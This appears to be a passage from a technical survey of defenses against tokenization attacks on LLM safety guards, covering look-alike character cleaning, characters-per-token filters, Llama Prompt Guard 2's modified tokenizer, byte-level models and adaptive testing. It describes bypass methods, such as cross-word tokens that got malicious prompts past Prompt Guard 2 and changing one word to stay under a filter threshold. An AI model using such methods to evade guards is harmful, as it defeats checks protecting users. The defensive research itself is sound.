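Unicode also publishes a list of look-alike characters, which has about 6,565 entries according to paultendo's *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*. The list is meant for detecting look-alikes, not for rewriting text. Software uses it to turn two strings into "skeletons" and checks whether the skeletons match. MetaCPAN's documentation for *Unicode::Security*, a library that does this, compares a skeleton to a hash code and says it isn't intended for display or storage.

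A guard that received skeletons instead of the original text would do badly on ordinary English. The list maps m to rn, 1 to l and 0 to O, so "10 mg" becomes "lO rng". The defense would cause the same fragmentation as the attack. In *confusable detection without nfkc*, paultendo mentions a tool that omits the m entry to reduce false alarms.

A narrower rule replaces look-alikes only in words that mix alphabets. It repairs "cancel" written with a Cyrillic а but leaves alone the Russian name Вера (Vera), which a letter-by-letter table would turn into "Bepa". The rule misses words written entirely in look-alikes, and it can flag "μg" (micrograms) if the μ is a Greek letter.

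Combining this step with NFKC requires a fixed order, because paultendo counts 31 characters that the two convert differently. For example, NFKC turns the old long s (ſ) into s, while the look-alike list turns it into f, so the result depends on which step runs first.

### Checking the original and the cleaned text

*basic-text 0.19.2* on Docs.rs summarizes advice from the web standards body W3C that normalization can remove distinctions users intended, so software should normalize only when needed and preferably only internally. This suggests that a guard should normalize a copy of the message and leave the original unchanged.

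But if the guard checks only the cleaned copy and the target receives the original, the guard approves a text that the target never processes. An instruction hidden in invisible characters would disappear from the copy and still reach the target. The guard should therefore check both versions and pass the message only if both are acceptable. (The operator could also send the cleaned copy to the target, but then any damage from cleaning reaches the target too.)

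Suppose a guard checks each message as received and again after cleaning, and flags it if either check does. If the first check misses 40 of 100 altered messages and the second misses 10, at most 10 get past both. If each check wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless messages, the two together wrongly flag at most 2 percent. The guard also has to run twice per message. Cleaning helps only against changes it reverses, so a message altered only by misspelling "lower" as "lwoer" gets the same result from both checks.

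### Counting characters per token

Anomaly detection looks for signs of disguise without trying to reverse it. *Broken-Token* uses a very simple measure:

characters per token = number of characters ÷ number of tokens

A low number of characters per token suggests encoded text, because BPE splits such text into many short tokens. In one example from the paper, GPT-4o's tokenizer splits 613 characters of a famous speech into 128 tokens, or 4.8 characters per token. After a simple cipher is applied, the same number of characters takes 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token.

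The researchers collected about 20,000 English prompts from seven public datasets and encoded each in five ways: reversed text, a letter-shifting cipher, digits in place of letters, and two computer encodings, Base64 and binary. For each of four tokenizers, they chose the threshold that best separated ordinary from encoded prompts.

They report accuracy but no separate false-alarm rate. Each comparison had equal numbers of ordinary and encoded prompts, so the accuracy figures still limit how high that rate could be. If accuracy is 99.6 percent, the filter misjudged 0.4 percent of all prompts, so it flagged at most 0.8 percent of the ordinary ones. The last two columns apply this calculation to the published, rounded figures.

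| Tokenizer | Threshold | Encoded prompts detected, at least | Ordinary prompts flagged, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 2.69 | 98.8% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o | 2.92 | 98.8% | 0.8% |
| Llama 3.2 | 2.71 | 99.4% | 0.4% |
| Gemma 3 | 2.81 | 98.2% | 1.2% |

These are excellent results for fully encoded English, and the measure adds little computation, since the software has to tokenize the text anyway. But flagging even 0.4 percent of harmless posts would be a lot for a large forum. On the invented platform, it would mean 3,960 of the 990,000 harmless posts each day.

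#### One changed word, two medicines and other languages

The next table applies the measure to invented texts. For the drug names, it uses the splits that *MedEIR* reports for a general-purpose tokenizer. A particular chat model's tokenizer may split them into fewer tokens.

| Text | Characters | Tokens | Characters per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sentence | 60 | 12 | 5.0 |
| The same sentence in a cipher | 60 | 40 | 1.5 |
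| Ordinary sentence with "lower" changed to "slower" | 61 | 15 | 4.1 |
| "ibuprofen, amoxicillin" | 22 | 9 | 2.4 |

The filter easily catches the cipher but misses the single changed word. At Qwen's threshold, the filter would flag the 60-character sentence only if it took at least 23 tokens, and one broken word adds only three. The study's digit-for-letter prompts had substitutions throughout, so its results don't apply to a forum user who disguises one insult.

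The filter would also flag the patient who answers a question about medicines with only two drug names. In a longer message, the other words usually raise the average number of characters per token. "Can I take ibuprofen with my other tablets?" has 43 characters and 12 tokens, or 3.6 characters per token, which is above every threshold.

Averaging helps attackers as well as patients, because ordinary text around an encoded passage can hide it. *Broken-Token* therefore also proposes a sliding window, which applies the measure to a few tokens at a time, and reports that the method works on texts of only about three tokens. A window that short would worsen the problem with drug names. Any three neighboring tokens in "ibuprofen" contain at most seven characters, including the space before the word, so they average at most about 2.3 characters per token.

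The measure fails for languages that a tokenizer always splits into many tokens. The researchers found that it was much worse at separating encoded text from ordinary Chinese and Arabic. Ghosh and Jyothi found that Qwen's tokenizer splits Tamil and Bengali almost into single characters. The filter would therefore flag nearly every message in those languages.

As a remedy, the researchers add GPT-2's older tokenizer, which often needs several tokens for one non-Latin character. They decode each token separately, add up the lengths of the results and divide the total by the length of the original text. The ratio is 1 for ordinary Latin text and higher for scripts such as Chinese. One three-character Chinese phrase takes six tokens, so its ratio is at least 2, because each token decodes to at least one character or placeholder.

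The software can then exempt such messages. This avoids false alarms but leaves disguised Chinese or Arabic unchecked, and the researchers didn't test disguised text in those scripts. Languages written in plain Latin letters aren't exempt, so they can still trigger false alarms if the main tokenizer splits them badly. An operator would have to measure ordinary messages in each language it serves before choosing a threshold.

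### Giving the guard the target's tokenizer

Some attacks, such as Chester's on a Unigram guard, depend on a difference between the guard's tokenizer and the target's. Using the same tokenizer for both removes this difference.

However, the target may still interpret those tokens better than the guard does. If both models receive "slower" as [sl, o, w, er], a large target can probably recover the word, but a small guard may not.

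In tests by Li and colleagues, Llama Guard 3 reduced successful attacks on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B about equally, although it shares a tokenizer with only the first. Two pairs of models are too few to show whether a shared tokenizer affects how well a guard model works, and the comparison is rough because the researchers selected different misspellings for each target.

Matching tokenizers also limits the choice of guard. A guard's weights depend on its tokenizer, so the operator needs a guard trained with the target's tokenizer and may have to replace it whenever the target changes. Schulz and colleagues avoided retraining the guard by translating the tokens from a second tokenizer. On a forum, the target is a person, so there is no tokenizer to match.

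### The modified tokenizer in Llama Prompt Guard 2

Meta instead modified the tokenizer of Llama Prompt Guard 2, a small classifier that detects jailbreaks and prompt injection. Meta's *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M* claims that the modified tokenizer resists attacks such as fragmented tokens and inserted spaces. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) calls it "a hardened tokenization mechanism".

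Chester examined the tokenizer's file and found that it applies NFKC and removes all spaces before Unigram splits the text. As a result, "lo wer" and "lower" produce the same tokens, so inserting spaces can't change the guard's classification. Gröndahl and colleagues used much the same defense for character-based classifiers in 2018.

The guarantee doesn't cover other ways of breaking up a word. Removing spaces also makes "now here" and "nowhere" identical to the guard, and it lets Unigram build tokens that cross the old word boundaries. Chester exploited this to get malicious prompts past the guard and showed that a Qwen model still understood one of them. A brief search found no other independent test of the tokenizer. Chester's test used a few handmade prompts, so it demonstrates a weakness but gives no success rate.

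Meta's own figures don't isolate the tokenizer's contribution either. At a setting that flags 1 percent of harmless prompts, the new guard detected 97.5 percent of attacks in a private English test set, compared with 21.2 percent for the previous version, but Meta attributes the improvement to a new training objective. Meta could measure the tokenizer's contribution by training the same guard with and without the modified tokenizer and testing both on altered prompts.

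### Models that read bytes or characters

A model that reads single bytes has only one token sequence for each text, which rules out non-canonical tokenizations. It has no merge list to edit and no faulty tokens made of several characters. It also uses at most four tokens per character, because UTF-8 never uses more than four bytes for one.

Models that read bytes remain open to other attacks. A Cyrillic а still differs from a Latin a, invisible characters still reach the model, and a misspelled request may still be unlike anything in the refusal training. A chat model also needs some way to mark turns, and if its software creates those markers from message text, outsiders can forge them. Some faulty tokens also remain, because thirteen of the 256 possible byte values never occur in valid UTF-8, so a model trained on valid text learns nothing about them. A service can block these bytes by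 rejecting invalid text.

The evidence on robustness is encouraging but indirect, because TokSuite and *Hierarchical Autoregressive Transformers* report gains on ordinary tasks, not on refusals or the detection of harmful text.

The main drawback of using bytes instead of tokens is longer sequences. The 60-character English sentence in the earlier example takes 12 tokens but 60 bytes, so standard attention has five times as many units to process and makes 25 times as many comparisons. Sixty Hindi letters take 180 bytes, so speakers of some languages would still be at a disadvantage. Alqahtani and colleagues conclude that sequence length and computing costs remain significant concerns in practice.

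Newer byte-level models group bytes to reduce computation. Alqahtani and colleagues describe BLT, a 2024 model that combines bytes into "patches" according to how predictable the text is. An unusual spelling makes the next byte harder to predict, so it might change the patches. An attacker could perhaps exploit this, as attackers exploit BPE's merges, so these models need tests for it.

### Which defenses address which attacks

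The middle columns separate guarantees from measured improvements. The last column lists important effects that the evidence above leaves open.

| Family | Stopped by design | Reduced in tests | Evidence missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-canonical tokenization | Re-encoding; byte-reading models | Training on random tokenizations, for question answering | Effect of that training on refusals |
| Small spelling changes | Removing spaces before tokenizing, for inserted spaces only | Tokenizer translation; a separate guard; training on misspelled requests, but with many wrong refusals | Refusals in byte-reading models; a controlled test of matched tokenizers |
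| Look-alike and invisible characters | Cleaning, for the characters it covers | Turning the text into a picture and reading it back | Checking both versions; characters-per-token filtering |
| Forged control tokens | Nameless tokenization, for identifiers but not for imitation text | Training models to separate instructions from data | Effect of Unicode cleaning on marker filters |
| Faulty tokens | Byte-reading models, for tokens of several characters | Replacing faulty tokens with smaller ones | Success rates against real services |
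| Inflated token counts | Token limits, for the cost of a single message | None | Characters-per-token filtering of padded messages |
| Altered tokenizer files | Checksums, for edits after approval | None | Reliable detection of tokens planted by a publisher |

No single defense covers more than a few rows, but some work well together. A text service could use re-encoding, nameless tokenization and checksums with little effect on its users. Spelling changes are harder to stop, because defending against them usually means judging whether unusual writing is suspicious.

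### Letting the attacker adapt

Tests with fixed attacks can make a defense look stronger than it is. Chennabasappa and colleagues report that Prompt Guard 2 reduced successful attacks by 57 percent on AgentDojo, a test of models that use tools. But they replayed recorded attacks, so nobody could change an attack after the guard caught it.

An attacker who can adapt to a defense may do much better. In *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text*, Kanwat (2026) retrained a guard until it missed only 0.8 to 1.6 percent of attacks on held-out tests, but a search that used the guard's scores still got past it on 47 of 50 items. That attack didn't exploit the tokenizer, but defenses against tokenization attacks also need to be tested against attackers who adapt. An attacker who knows which look-alike characters a filter replaces can use a different one, and one who knows the characters-per-token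 threshold can change just one word to avoid crossing it.

Repeated attempts also make a low miss rate less reassuring. If each attempt has probability p of getting through and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt has an independent 1 percent chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. A service can limit the number of attempts, but someone with several accounts may get around the limit.

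In a useful test, therefore, the attacker would know how the defense works and have a set number of attempts, and only messages that the target still understands would count. Testers should use the same settings to measure false alarms on misspelled symptoms, drug names, code and messages in every language the service supports. Otherwise, an operator could tighten the filter until the attacks fail without noticing that it also blocks messages from many patients.

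Testers should check defenses that work by design, such as re-encoding, for messages that bypass them. No choice of tokens gets past re-encoding if every message goes through it, but some messages, such as tool results, may reach the model by another route.
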